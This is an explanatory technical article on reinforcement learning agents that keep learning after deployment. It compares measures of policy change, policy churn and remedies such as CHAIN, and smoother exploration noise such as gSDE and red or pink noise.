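# Exploration methods that keep a deployed reinforcement learning agent's behaviour stable

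## What does it mean for a learning agent's behaviour to be stable?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trying actions and observing the results. Most agents do their learning before anyone relies on them. An agent that continues learning afterwards has to keep trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and each batch of results may change its rule for choosing actions. The people it affects can notice both the trials and the rule changes. For example, a health app that has reminded someone to walk every morning for a month might send nothing for three days, because its algorithm has little data on the effect of sending no reminder, and then resume at a different hour because the new data changed its estimates. Researchers have developed several ways to limit such changes without stopping the learning,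 and they mean different things by "stable".

At each decision time, the agent observes a state, which describes the current situation. For the app, the state might include the hour, the user's location and how far the user has walked. The agent then takes an action (sending a reminder or not) and receives a reward, a number that the designers chose to represent success. The action can also affect the next state. Some tasks come in episodes with a beginning and an end, such as one game or one patient's course of treatment, while others continue without a set end. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It usually gives the probability of each action in a given state, such as a 0.7 probability of sending a reminder. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected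 total reward, with later rewards often counting for less.

The agent gathers its own data, so it learns little about other actions if it always takes the one that looks best, but it gives up reward if it keeps trying the others. Exploration means choosing actions in order to learn about them. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent acts at random with a small probability, epsilon, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. With two actions and an epsilon of 0.1, it takes the favoured action 95% of the time. Thompson sampling instead bases the randomness on the agent's uncertainty. The agent maintains a probability distribution over how the environment might work, draws one possibility from it, and acts as though that draw were true. It therefore takes each action with the probability it currently assigns to that action being the best. Amin and colleagues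 note that an agent can keep one draw for a whole episode. With either method, outsiders see the behaviour policy, which is the policy that acts in the world, including its exploration.

Theorists usually score a learner by its regret, which is the total reward the best policy would have earned minus what the learner earned while learning. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that nobody can observe regret in a real deployment, since computing it requires knowing the best policy. Regret also doesn't measure how stable the behaviour was, so an agent that alternates every morning between two actions tied for best has zero regret.

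### Why go on learning after deployment?

The usual practice is to train an agent, freeze its policy and then deploy it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this "train-then-fix". Their examples include AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the agents that steered stratospheric balloons and controlled the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. The agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo is another example. Gazi and colleagues explain that freezing worked there because the developers had a faithful simulator in which crashes did no harm, and because the controls, scoring and physics stayed much the same from race to race, although opponents varied.

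Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployments lack that constancy. Their claim covers what they call measurable deployment, where the agent cannot reach an optimal policy with the capacity, data and time it has, but still receives a trustworthy reward signal after release. There, they argue, the best agent never stops learning. The agent's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommender reshapes a viewer's tastes. Seasons, wear and markets change them too. The designers may revise the goal, and situations turn up that no finite training phase contained. (The argument has a limit, which they accept: a checkers program that has provably solved checkers has nothing left to learn.)

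Gazi and colleagues write that fixed policies derived from a health app's earlier participants are often suboptimal for new ones. HeartSteps, an app that promotes physical activity, has served sedentary adults in the American Midwest, then people with stage 1 hypertension in the Northwest, and then adults with obesity in the Southwest. But users can delete an app that pesters them, so an agent has less room to experiment in a health app than in a racing simulator.

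To test the argument, Behdin and colleagues simulated an agent that had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there while friction at the joint grew, roughly with the square of time, to imitate rust. The agent learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copied its policy and ran the copy without further learning. Without rust, the copies matched the learner once it had converged. With rust, the copies' performance declined while the learner stayed near the best attainable performance, and the same trend appeared across 30 runs. The researchers concede that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap. The simulation also had no users to be bothered by changes in behaviour, and the researchers measured reward rather than how much the learner's behaviour changed over the run.

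The commercial examples that Behdin and colleagues give are larger and harder to interpret. Cursor Tab, which suggests code edits to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day, learns from users' reactions in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. Its makers reported in 2025 that it showed 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021, Lyft introduced an algorithm that matches drivers with riders and updates itself from the outcomes, and the company credited it with over $30 million in extra revenue a year. Both sets of figures come from the companies, and Behdin and colleagues don't compare either system with one that retrains less often, such as monthly. The gains may well be real, but the figures don't show how much of them came from learning so often.

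One objection to continual learning is that testers can examine a frozen policy at length before release and catalogue its failures, but cannot do this for a policy that does not exist yet. Behdin and colleagues answer that a frozen policy gets worse as the world changes, until someone retrains it. This does not show that a continual learner fails more gently, but it does weaken the case for freezing a policy to keep behaviour stable. Each retraining replaces the old policy all at once, so users see a long period of stable behaviour and then a sudden change. Behdin and colleagues also accept that scheduled retraining is a kind of learning rule, in which people usually decide the timing. On that view, an agent that is frozen and periodically retrained is a learning agent that changes rarely and perhaps by a lot.

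### Four properties that share a name

A learning agent's behaviour is stable, in the broad sense, if what an observer sees it do changes only gradually as it learns. Researchers have mostly pursued narrower properties.

The most literal of these meanings comes from robotics, where stable behaviour is steady action within an episode. A motor command that swings rapidly back and forth makes a machine shake, even if the policy behind it never changes. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this steadiness action smoothness and measures it by the amount of high-frequency content in the stream of actions. It also separates two properties of the policy itself: low sensitivity to the inputs that arrive over time, and low sensitivity to small changes of input in any direction, which matters when sensors are noisy. The smoothness measure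 leaves out the randomness from sampling actions, because it is meant for an agent that acts deterministically once deployed. If an agent still explores, this randomness may be much of what people see, so a good smoothness score is weak evidence about its visible behaviour.

A second property is that successive policies differ only slightly. Individual actions may remain as jittery as before, as long as their probabilities change slowly. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) limits how much one update can change the policy, and many later methods do the same.

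In other settings, the number of changes matters and their size hardly does. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (Bai, Xie and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of medicine, where experts approve a fixed treatment policy and must approve every replacement, so a small revision goes through the same process as a large one. *A Benchmark for Low-Switching-Cost Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates the policy being trained, which can be updated any number of times in the background, from the policy that is deployed. Only replacing the deployed policy counts as a change.

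The last property is that reward should not drop while the agent learns. Schulman and colleagues proved that an idealised form of their method never lowers expected reward from one policy to the next, because it penalises each update for its distance from the old policy. The penalty the theory calls for would make the steps very small, so their practical algorithm uses a looser limit, under which expected reward tends not to fall but still can. A related requirement is that the learner should not perform far worse than a baseline policy, often the system already in use. Neither requirement constrains behaviour directly. A delivery robot that abandons its usual route for an equally fast one across town has lost no reward, but its behaviour has changed for people on both routes. Avoiding a loss of reward also does not prevent harm unless the reward function penalises the harm.

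*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) studies behavioural consistency, the similarity between two agents that the same algorithm produces in independent training runs. This differs from the other properties, which concern one agent over time.

### How to measure a change of policy

Policy distances put a number on how differently two policies act. The easiest to interpret is total variation. Fix a state, take the difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to each action, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the sum:

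TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

The total variation between the old and new policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. It runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no action in common. If it is 0.05, one can arrange the random draws so that the two policies take the same action 95% of the time, a fact that Schulman and colleagues use in one of their proofs.

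KL divergence works with ratios instead. As *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) writes it, one draws actions from the first policy and averages the logarithm of the first policy's probability divided by the second's:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. If the first policy sometimes takes an action that the second never takes, the divergence is infinite, though it may be modest in the other order. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A limit on KL therefore also limits total variation, but KL can be huge even when total variation is small. Schulman and colleagues limit the divergence of the old policy from the new. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on their guarantee, limits the divergence in the opposite order and argues that the guarantee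 still holds.

Both formulas compare policies in a single state. To compare them across many states, one can take the largest difference in any state or the average difference over the states that the agent visits. Schulman and colleagues use the largest difference in their theory but the average in their working algorithm, because a separate constraint on every state is impractical. The average can stay small even when the agent's behaviour reverses completely in a state that seldom occurs. This is a concern with neural networks, where an update can change the preferred action in states unrelated to the data it used, an effect that researchers call policy churn.

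Switching cost counts policy changes without measuring the distance between policies. Bai and colleagues distinguish two versions. The global switching cost is the number of times the acting policy changes from one episode to the next. The local switching cost counts, for each change, the combinations of state and time step at which the chosen action differs. If the app reverses its choice for both weekday and weekend mornings in one release, that is one global switch and two local ones. The local cost is at least as large as the global cost, and *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process with Low Switching Cost* (2021) gives its upper bound as the global cost times the number of states times the length of an episode. This bound is no help when there are infinitely many states, which is the paper's main reason for preferring the global count.

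### One reminder, two routes

Suppose the app decides once a day whether to send a morning reminder. With no evidence either way, it sends one with probability 0.5. The evidence then comes to favour reminders, so the probability should rise to 1.0. It could get there in one jump or in ten steps of 0.05.

| | One jump | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of policy | 1 | 10 |
| Largest single change, in total variation | 0.5 | 0.05 |
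| Total variation, summed over all changes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| KL divergence of new policy from old, summed | 0.69 | 0.12 |

The jump is ten times as stable as the steps if we count changes, but only a tenth as stable if we measure the largest single change. The sum of the total variations is the same for both routes because they cover the same total distance.

Splitting a route into smaller steps lowers the total in the KL row (which uses natural logarithms), because for small changes KL grows roughly with the square of the step. KL also differs between steps of equal size. It is about 0.051 for the move from 0.95 to 1.0, ten times as much as for the move from 0.50 to 0.55. If we instead measure the KL of the old policy from the new one, the total is infinite for both routes, because the final policy never skips a reminder and every earlier one sometimes does. An agent with a finite limit on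 KL in that order could therefore approach 1.0 but not reach it.

To a user, the app would look most erratic before its policy has changed at all, because when the probability of a reminder is 0.5, each morning's behaviour is as likely to differ from the previous morning's as to match it. At 0.95, consecutive mornings still differ about one time in ten. The jump ends this irregularity at once, while the ten steps prolong it, although each step adds only about one reminder in twenty mornings, which few people would notice. The effect on reward depends on whether the evidence was right. If daily reminders in fact drive people away, the jump brings the full loss immediately, while the steps leave time to find out.

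These lines of work developed separately, and no single research programme is called behavioural stability. Bai and colleagues trace low switching cost to bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among a few options, and to the theory of online learning. Schulman and colleagues started from Kakade and Langford's (2002) conservative policy iteration, which mixes a portion of a new policy into the old one. In *To Switch or Not to Switch?*, Ma, Yang and Szabó (2024) approached the gap by way of switching costs. They objected that existing costs depend on whether two policies differ but not on how much, although employees, for instance, normally find it harder to learn a new skill than to move to another team with similar tasks. They propose a family of costs that contains both counts as special cases and can also include the amount of probability that moves from one group of actions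 to another. If the groups are "send" and "don't send", this amount equals the total variation, which is 0.5 for the jump. But their agent gets only one chance to switch, based on stored data, so the method never compares one jump with ten steps.

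## Why does behaviour shift abruptly while an agent learns?

When the reminder app breaks its routine, a user can't tell from one morning whether it was experimenting or an update had changed its policy, but the two causes need different remedies. If the developers stop the updates, the policy stays fixed but the agent keeps experimenting at the same rate. If they stop the experiments, so that the agent always takes its top-rated action, any change in its action in a given state comes from the updates.

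In agents built on neural networks, many of the changes that updates make to behaviour in a given state don't follow from new evidence about that state, because of policy churn.

### How an update reaches states outside its data

A value-based agent estimates, for each action in each state, how much reward will follow. The action with the highest estimate is the greedy action. A lookup table can store these values separately, so that correcting one leaves the rest alone. A neural network computes all of them from one shared set of parameters. At each update it takes a small batch of past experience, measures the errors in its estimates, and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that reduces those errors (a gradient step). Values in states outside the batch shift as well. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give the approximate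 size of this side effect:

change in value at y ≈ α · [g(y) · g(x)] · δ(x)

Here x is a state and action in the batch, y is one outside it, α is the step size and δ(x) is the error at x. The gradient g measures how strongly an output depends on each parameter. The product in brackets is large when the outputs at x and y depend on the same parameters in similar ways, and it is zero for a lookup table.

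In an invented example, the app's network values a reminder on rainy Tuesdays at 1.00 and no reminder at 0.99. The next update uses a single record from a sunny Sunday, when a reminder did worse than predicted by 0.5. With a step size of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.4, the value of a Tuesday reminder changes by 0.1 × 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.02, to 0.98. If the value of sending nothing stays at 0.99, a greedy app switches from always sending a reminder on such days to never sending one, which is a total variation of 1. This happens even though the update used no data from Tuesdays and the two values differ by only 0.01 before and after it. With an epsilon of 0.1, the probability of a reminder still drops from 0.95 to 0.05.

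Behaviour shifts abruptly because the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value. Under a softmax policy, action probabilities rise smoothly with the values. In the same case, the probability of the initially better action would fall from about 0.525 to 0.475 at a temperature of 0.1, where temperature controls how strongly the policy favours the better action.

When two actions have nearly equal values, an agent's greedy choice can flip repeatedly, even if the agent stores its values in a lookup table. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) describe an agent with two actions whose true values are almost equal and far above its initial estimates. If the agent updates the two estimates in turn, the one it has just raised is always higher, so the greedy choice can flip at every update. They constructed this example to show what is possible, while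 their main study measured what happens in ordinary training.

### How often the greedy action changes

The 2022 study used two agents on 15 Atari games. DoubleDQN is a variant of DQN, the agent that learned Atari games from screen images. R2D2 has a larger network with a memory and gathers data from 192 copies of the game at once. Both agents keep an older copy of their value network, called the target network, to stabilise learning. Schaul and colleagues compared the current network with the target network when the target was exactly one update behind, using states drawn from the agent's stored experience. For greedy policies, the average total variation between the two is the share of states where their top-rated actions differ.

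Each update changed the greedy action in an average of about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. DoubleDQN updates once every 16 frames, or roughly a quarter of a second of play, from a batch of 32 transitions. At a rate near 10%, the greedy action in the average state changes about a million times over ten million updates. In an informal survey of more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, the median guess was that changing the greedy action in 10% of states would take 1,000 updates.

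In most games, R2D2's policy after 100 updates differed from the policy before them in 20% to 60% of states, not much more than after 20 updates. The changes don't simply add up, which is consistent with the agent switching back and forth between actions in some states and keeping the same action in others.

An agent's behaviour can also keep changing after its score stops improving. In Pong, DoubleDQN's greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the score had levelled off at what was arguably the optimum. The researchers examined this more closely in Catch, a toy game in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball. Once the agent had mastered the game, most changes happened while the ball was still high and the exact move hardly mattered, and the critical moves changed less and less often. The paddle might therefore wander visibly even while the score is stable.

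### What causes the churn

Schaul and colleagues altered the agents one feature at a time to see which alterations reduced churn.

| Alteration | Effect on churn |
|---|---|
| Offering all 18 Atari actions, including redundant ones | Little change |
| Training on data from a frozen policy | Still high |
| Also replacing the network's own estimates of future reward, as training targets, with observed returns | Similar level |
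| Using Advantage Learning, which widens the gap between the best action and the rest | Substantially lower |
| Freezing all layers of the network except the last | Much lower |

In the second row, churn persisted even when the data source was fixed, so a feedback loop between the agent's changing policy and its changing data does not explain it. The last row suggests that deep networks are a cause. Churn was much lower when only the final layer was trained, which makes the network a linear function of fixed features, than when two or more layers were trained.

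A deep network alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause abrupt shifts. When the researchers trained one to classify handwritten digits, its predicted label for the average image changed only about ten times over the whole of training. They therefore hypothesise that the shifts require both a network in which each update can affect every state and noisy updates, whether from small batches, large steps or unreliable targets. This hypothesis fits the experiments and is consistent with the role of near-ties, since a small disturbance can only flip a choice that was close.

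It was unclear in 2022 whether actor-critic agents, which have a separate policy network, would churn as much. A preliminary test on one of them found comparable rates, which fell to zero as the researchers lowered the learning rate to zero. Tang and Berseth later saw churn fade with the learning rate in PPO, another actor-critic agent. A developer who plans to freeze the policy can end training this way, but an agent that has to keep learning can't take its learning rate to zero.

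### Churn as hidden exploration

An agent that always acts greedily still tries many things if its greedy policy changes several times a second. Schaul and colleagues suggest that this churn is a significant, unintended source of exploration. They tested this on DoubleDQN by removing deliberate exploration and churn, separately and together. They removed deliberate exploration by setting epsilon to 0 instead of 0.01, and removed most of the churn from behaviour by letting the target network choose the actions, since it changes only once every 7,500 updates.

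With epsilon at 0, the agent performed well in many games. Acting with the target network sometimes lowered scores even though epsilon-greedy exploration continued. With both changes together, performance collapsed in most games. The collapse is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because it shows that the agent could do without epsilon only while churn was there to replace it. (Acting with an old network also delays the use of new knowledge, but the delay is 120,000 frames in a run of 200 million, so it is unlikely to explain a collapse.)

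One reason for caution is that the runs with epsilon at 0 still had a phase of heavy random exploration in the first 2% of training. R2D2 had no such phase, and without epsilon its exploration seemed to suffer in half of the games despite its high churn. Schaul and colleagues think the missing phase partly explains this. R2D2 also passes through far fewer distinct networks, tens of thousands compared with about ten million, which may be another part of the explanation. Each setting also had only three runs per game.

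If the hypothesis is right, suppressing churn to steady an agent's behaviour may also remove exploration the agent relied on, and designers would have to add some deliberately. Schaul and colleagues favour separating exploration from learning anyway, because engineers could then tune each independently.

The price may be small, however. In a further experiment, the researchers gave DoubleDQN a separate acting network, refreshed from the learning network at various intervals. Refreshing it every 1,000 updates or so, about four minutes of play, kept most of the exploration benefit, though some games gained from faster refreshes. Advantage Learning also trained successfully with epsilon at 0 despite its lower churn. So these agents seem to need only a small part of the churn they produce. But a policy that changes less often may change more each time. If DoubleDQN's changes accumulate as R2D2's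 do, each refresh could alter the greedy action in a fifth or more of all states at once. (A later section takes up how few policies an agent needs.)

### The chain effect

Tang and Berseth treat churn mainly as a defect. They analyse both policy churn and value churn, the unintended change in value estimates outside the batch. In an actor-critic agent, each can increase the other. An update to the value network distorts its estimates in states outside the batch. The policy network then learns from those estimates and shifts towards the wrong actions, and its update also disturbs its actions in other states. The next value update computes its targets from the disturbed values and actions. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the chain effect and derive the bias it introduces over two successive updates. They do not establish how large the bias grows over a long run.

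PPO limits how far an update may change action probabilities, but only for states in the batch. The analysis also shows that churn can push the probabilities in other states past this limit.

Their remedy, CHAIN, adds a penalty to the usual training objective. At each update the agent draws a second batch, the reference batch, and the penalty discourages the network's outputs on it from moving. For the value network the full objective is

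usual loss + λ · average of [Q_now(s, a) − Q_previous(s, a)]²

where Q is the value estimate, the average runs over the reference batch and λ sets the strength. Ideally the penalty would compare the networks just before and just after the coming update. The later one doesn't exist yet, so CHAIN compares the current network with the one before it. A similar term penalises changes in the policy, and an agent can use either term or both. The second batch doubles the data per update, although Tang and Berseth report similar running times.

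A 2024 study tested CHAIN with six algorithms, on 20 tasks with live interaction and eight fixed datasets. In MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, DoubleDQN's greedy action changed in over 20% of states within 20 updates. CHAIN reduced these changes substantially and raised scores, most clearly in Asterix and Seaquest. The largest gains came with big networks. With networks four times the usual width, PPO's final score rose from 3,014 to 4,917 on a simulated four-legged robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 on a simulated humanoid. Gains were more modest for two other actor-critic agents, TD3 and SAC. For these, the policy penalty often helped and the value penalty helped slightly, but combining them did not readily improve results further.

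Tang and Berseth argue that CHAIN does something a lower learning rate wouldn't. The evidence is good for TD3, where halving the learning rate cut the score on a simulated walker from 4,059 to 2,775. But their own results for DoubleDQN are evidence against the claim, since halving the rate raised the score from 15.1 to 19.3 in Asterix and from 49.2 to 55.8 in Freeway. A developer with a value-based agent such as DoubleDQN should probably try a lower rate before CHAIN.

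### Churn over a sequence of tasks

Those experiments kept the task fixed, but a deployed agent is more likely to face changing conditions. The main worry in that setting has been loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) connects this loss to churn. As a network trains on one task after another, its gradients for different inputs become more alike. This increases the overlap term in the formula above, so each update disturbs other outputs more, which in turn makes the gradients even more alike. On this account, an agent's behaviour could become more erratic the longer it keeps learning in a changing world.

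On sequences of levels from 16 ProcGen video games, a version of CHAIN's churn penalty adapted to changing tasks scored best in 14, ahead of ordinary PPO, several published remedies, and a PPO agent that restarted from scratch at every change of task. Its total score was 101.8, against 55.0 for ordinary PPO and 70.8 for restarting. The comparison with restarting matters for stability because a restart discards all learned behaviour, which is about the most abrupt change an agent can make. The results were less clear on four classic control problems. The churn penalty had the best total but won only one problem outright, MountainCar, and a method that pulls the parameters towards their initial values did better on the other three taken together.

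Another approach builds the restraint into the network. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* proposes layers that blend a fixed pathway with a learned one, and proves that this puts an upper bound on churn. These layers performed similarly to the leading training-based methods and have no penalty strength to tune.

### Do these gains refute the exploration hypothesis?

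Agents mostly do better with less churn, whereas one might expect them to do worse if churn were useful exploration. But the experiments don't test that hypothesis directly. CHAIN reduces churn without eliminating it, and the acting-network experiment had already suggested that a small amount is enough. The agents also had other ways to explore. DoubleDQN in MinAtar still acted at random 10% of the time at the end of its exploration schedule, ten times the rate in the 2022 study, and TD3, SAC and PPO all add randomness to their actions. A more direct test would run CHAIN with epsilon at 0.

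Schaul and colleagues stabilised the network that acts and left the learning network to churn, whereas Tang and Berseth stabilised the learning itself. Churn could well both damage the estimates and diversify the data, with the net effect depending on how much other exploration there is. Results on fixed datasets support the idea that churn damages the estimates. An agent that learns from stored data doesn't explore, yet the policy penalty raised the average score of one such algorithm on five of six maze datasets, though several of the differences were within the margin of error.

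In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the churn penalty made PPO learn slowly at first. The task needs more exploration than the other control problems, and Tang and colleagues suggest that reducing churn may also slow the spread of exploratory behaviour from one state to others. The agent with the penalty still had a higher average score, −246 against −347 for ordinary PPO, which learned faster before its performance collapsed.

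Churn can also work against exploration. In a grid world in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), errors that spread through the value network led PPO to avoid a room on the best route, and it settled on a worse one. A variant that evaluated each policy for longer before changing it found the best route. On balance, the evidence supports only a weaker form of the hypothesis. Some churn can substitute for missing exploration, but not reliably, and an agent that explores deliberately can probably benefit from losing most of its churn.

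### Language models

The two suspected contributors to churn are both present when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. All outputs share one network, and *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) notes that this stage uses much smaller batches than earlier training. However, there is little direct evidence, and it covers whole training runs or stages instead of single updates.

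*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) checked whether training models to judge their own abilities had changed which queries they could answer. On average, 4.5% of queries switched between "can" and "cannot". Chance alone could explain this, because the study labelled each query from five sampled answers, and resampling an unchanged model would have switched about 5.4%. Any measurement of churn in a system that samples its outputs needs this kind of baseline. The Atari studies avoided the problem by comparing top-rated actions, which involve no sampling.

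Other work does find real shifts. The Tülu 3 models picked up unintended habits from example answers, and *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked those habits through two later stages of training, the last of which was reinforcement learning. Some habits grew stronger and others weaker, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) reports a more drastic change. One training variant reached 51.9 on a mathematics test, then fell to 26.3 by step 1,237 as its outputs became far more random. A variant that accepted or rejected whole sequences of text, instead of masking single tokens, stayed stable for 2,160 steps. Such a collapse is easy to detect because the score falls too, whereas the Atari agents changed their preferred actions at every update while their scores held steady.

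## Can exploratory actions be made less erratic?

A robot that explores in the usual way shakes even if nobody updates its policy. Its actions are continuous quantities, such as the force in a motor, and the standard way to explore is to add a small random number to each one:

action at time t = μ(s) + ε_t

Here μ(s) is the action the policy prefers in state s. At every step, the agent draws ε_t from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independently of earlier draws. Two successive draws typically differ by about 1.4σ, so the command jumps by more than a typical perturbation.

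Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, describe shaking, worn motors and poor exploration on three real robots. Exploration is poor despite the varied commands because a limb responds slowly. Its movement depends roughly on the average of recent commands, so independent perturbations mostly cancel. If a robot takes 30 commands a second and each perturbation has standard deviation σ, their average over one second has a standard deviation of σ/√30, or about 0.18σ, whereas a single perturbation held for the whole second would keep the full σ. Exploration gets worse at higher control rates because more perturbations are averaged together.

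Some production bidding systems keep each deviation small by capping the size of the noise. Limiting the exploratory policy's KL divergence from the current policy has the same effect. But successive deviations are still unrelated, and they have to resemble each other for the shaking to stop.

### Noise as a function of the state

State-dependent exploration replaces the random number with a random function of the state. Raffin and colleagues adapted an older version of the idea to neural networks and called the result generalised state-dependent exploration, or gSDE. It works as follows:

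1. The policy network turns the state s into a list of features z(s), which are the values in its last layer before the output.
2. The agent draws a matrix θ of random weights from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero.
3. At each step, the agent takes the action a = μ(s) + θ z(s).
4. After n steps, the agent draws a new matrix.

Suppose a joint has two features with values 0.80 and 0.30, and the agent has drawn the weights 0.15 and −0.10. The perturbation is (0.15 × 0.80) + (−0.10 × 0.30) = 0.09. One step later the features are 0.82 and 0.29, and the perturbation is 0.094, almost the same as before because the state has barely changed. With independent noise of similar size, the second perturbation could just as easily have been −0.09. The agent takes the same action whenever it returns to the same state, until it draws a new matrix or updates its policy.

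The resampling interval n sets how long this consistency lasts. With n = 1, the noise is independent at each step. With n equal to the episode's length, the agent follows the older method, which drew the noise weights once per episode and so explored too little in long episodes. The perturbation jumps at every resampling, so a robot using gSDE moves smoothly only between resamplings. The agent can also calculate the standard deviation of the noise in each action, which is √(Σ(σᵢzᵢ)²), where zᵢ is the value of feature i and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the noise weight on that feature. Algorithms such as SAC and PPO need this to compute the probability of an action.

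Raffin and colleagues measured smoothness with a continuity cost, which is 100 times the average squared change in action from one step to the next, with each change expressed as a fraction of the largest possible one. A cost of 4 means the action typically changes by a fifth of its range at each step. They trained SAC on four simulated walking and running tasks, with ten runs of a million steps for each method. In the table, the first number is the return (total reward) of the learned policy with exploration switched off, and the second is the continuity cost during training.

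| Exploration | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2562 / 2.6 | 2600 / 2.0 | 1661 / 1.8 | 2216 / 1.8 |
| Independent noise | 2994 / 4.8 | 3394 / 5.1 | 2434 / 3.6 | 2225 / 3.6 |
| Parameter noise | 2834 / 2.9 | 3294 / 2.1 | 1685 / 2.2 | 2294 / 1.8 |
| gSDE, n = 8 | 2850 / 4.1 | 3459 / 3.9 | 2646 / 2.4 | 2341 / 2.5 |
| gSDE, n = 64 | 2970 / 3.5 | 3160 / 3.5 | 2476 / 2.0 | 2324 / 2.3 |
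| gSDE, once per episode | 2741 / 3.1 | 3044 / 2.6 | 2503 / 1.8 | 2267 / 2.2 |

With an interval of n = 8, gSDE cut the continuity cost by 15% to a third compared with independent noise. Its average return was higher in three of the four tasks, but the gap reached about twice its standard error only on Walker2D. Longer intervals gave smoother motion and, in most cases, somewhat lower returns. Some of the continuity cost remains even without exploration, because a robot has to move its legs to run.

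The case for gSDE over parameter noise is weaker. Parameter noise, which perturbs the policy network's weights, was smoother than gSDE with n = 8 in all four tasks. Its returns were close to gSDE's in three tasks and much lower in Hopper.

The tests on real robots are better evidence that independent noise is a practical problem. The first used a flexible robot neck that four tendons pull into position. Raffin and colleagues had to stop the run with independent noise early because the noise was damaging the tendons. They then trained two controllers for two hours each, one with gSDE and one with a filter that removed rapid changes from the commands. Both reached their targets with average errors below 3 mm. The gSDE controller's output changed by 0.20 degrees per step on average, compared with 0.38 for the filtered controller and 0.16 for a conventional controller built from a model of the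 neck. These figures describe the finished controllers, so they don't measure how smoothly the neck moved during training.

The other two robots also learned without a simulator or a filter. A four-legged robot learned to walk in about eight hours of interaction spread over several days. A radio-controlled car learned to drive round a track in under 30 minutes, with a safety driver who intervened before crashes.

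### Noise that is correlated in time

Another approach leaves the state out and makes each random number resemble the ones before it. Engineers describe such noise by its colour, which depends on how its power is spread over frequencies f:

power at frequency f ∝ 1 / f^β

Independent noise is white, with β = 0. Pink noise has β = 1 and red noise has β = 2, so more of their power lies in slow drifts. The colour changes how successive perturbations are related, but not the distribution of any single perturbation. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026) explains that drawing correlated values one at a time takes a lot of computation, so the agent generates a long sequence in advance and reads from it.

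López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, first drove a simulated robot arm with noise alone for 50 steps at a time. On average, the gripper got 24.5 cm from its starting point with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red. The jerk (here, how sharply the commands change direction) fell from 2.35 with white noise to 0.12 with red. The more erratic commands moved the arm less because of the cancelling effect.

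They then trained SAC on four manipulation tasks, three with this arm and one with a simulated hand, with 30 runs per method on each task. The methods were 49 combinations of starting and ending colour, plus gSDE. The table below shows learning efficiency, which is the average success rate over training, measured in standard deviations above or below white noise.

| Exploration | Jerk, relative to white noise | Learning efficiency |
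|---|---|---|
| White noise | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pink noise | 0.53 | +0.35 |
| Red noise | 0.32 | +0.26 |
| gSDE | 0.44 | −0.75 |

Red noise therefore cut the jerk by about two thirds without measurably impairing learning. Most of the gain in learning came from the easiest task, moving the gripper to a target. When the arm had to pick up a block, it learned significantly more slowly with 15 of the 48 coloured schedules than with white noise. López and Cruz suggest that strongly correlated noise can keep the gripper open or shut for long periods, so the robot seldom discovers how to grasp.

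gSDE was smoother than white noise, as in 2020, but led to the worst learning of all 50 strategies. López and Cruz drew a new gSDE matrix only at the start of each episode, so a shorter interval, such as n = 8, might have done better. But their episodes lasted only 50 to 100 steps, and Raffin and colleagues had found little loss at n = 64, so the interval alone probably doesn't explain the poor learning.

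The colour of the noise late in training had almost no effect on learning. Ending with red noise instead of white reduced jerk by 40% to 51%, depending on the task, and left success rates unchanged. This would be useful for a deployed agent, because all of its exploration happens late in training. However, SAC reduces the size of its noise as training proceeds, which is probably why the colour stopped affecting learning. An agent in a changing environment may have to keep its noise large, and the colour could then affect learning again.

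Red noise can also drift to the edge of the available range and stay there, as it did in simulated paths in *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise*. López and Cruz removed drifts slower than one episode, and their episodes were short. They think pink noise may still be the better default for long tasks. They computed jerk from the simulated commands and have not yet tested the noise on a physical robot.

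### Repeating a random action

Adding noise makes no sense when the agent chooses between a few distinct actions, such as sending a reminder or not. Epsilon-greedy exploration has the same defect there as white noise. With four actions and an epsilon of 0.1, the chance that exploration picks a particular action five times in a row is 0.025⁵, or about one in a hundred million, so the agent rarely gets more than a few steps from its usual path.

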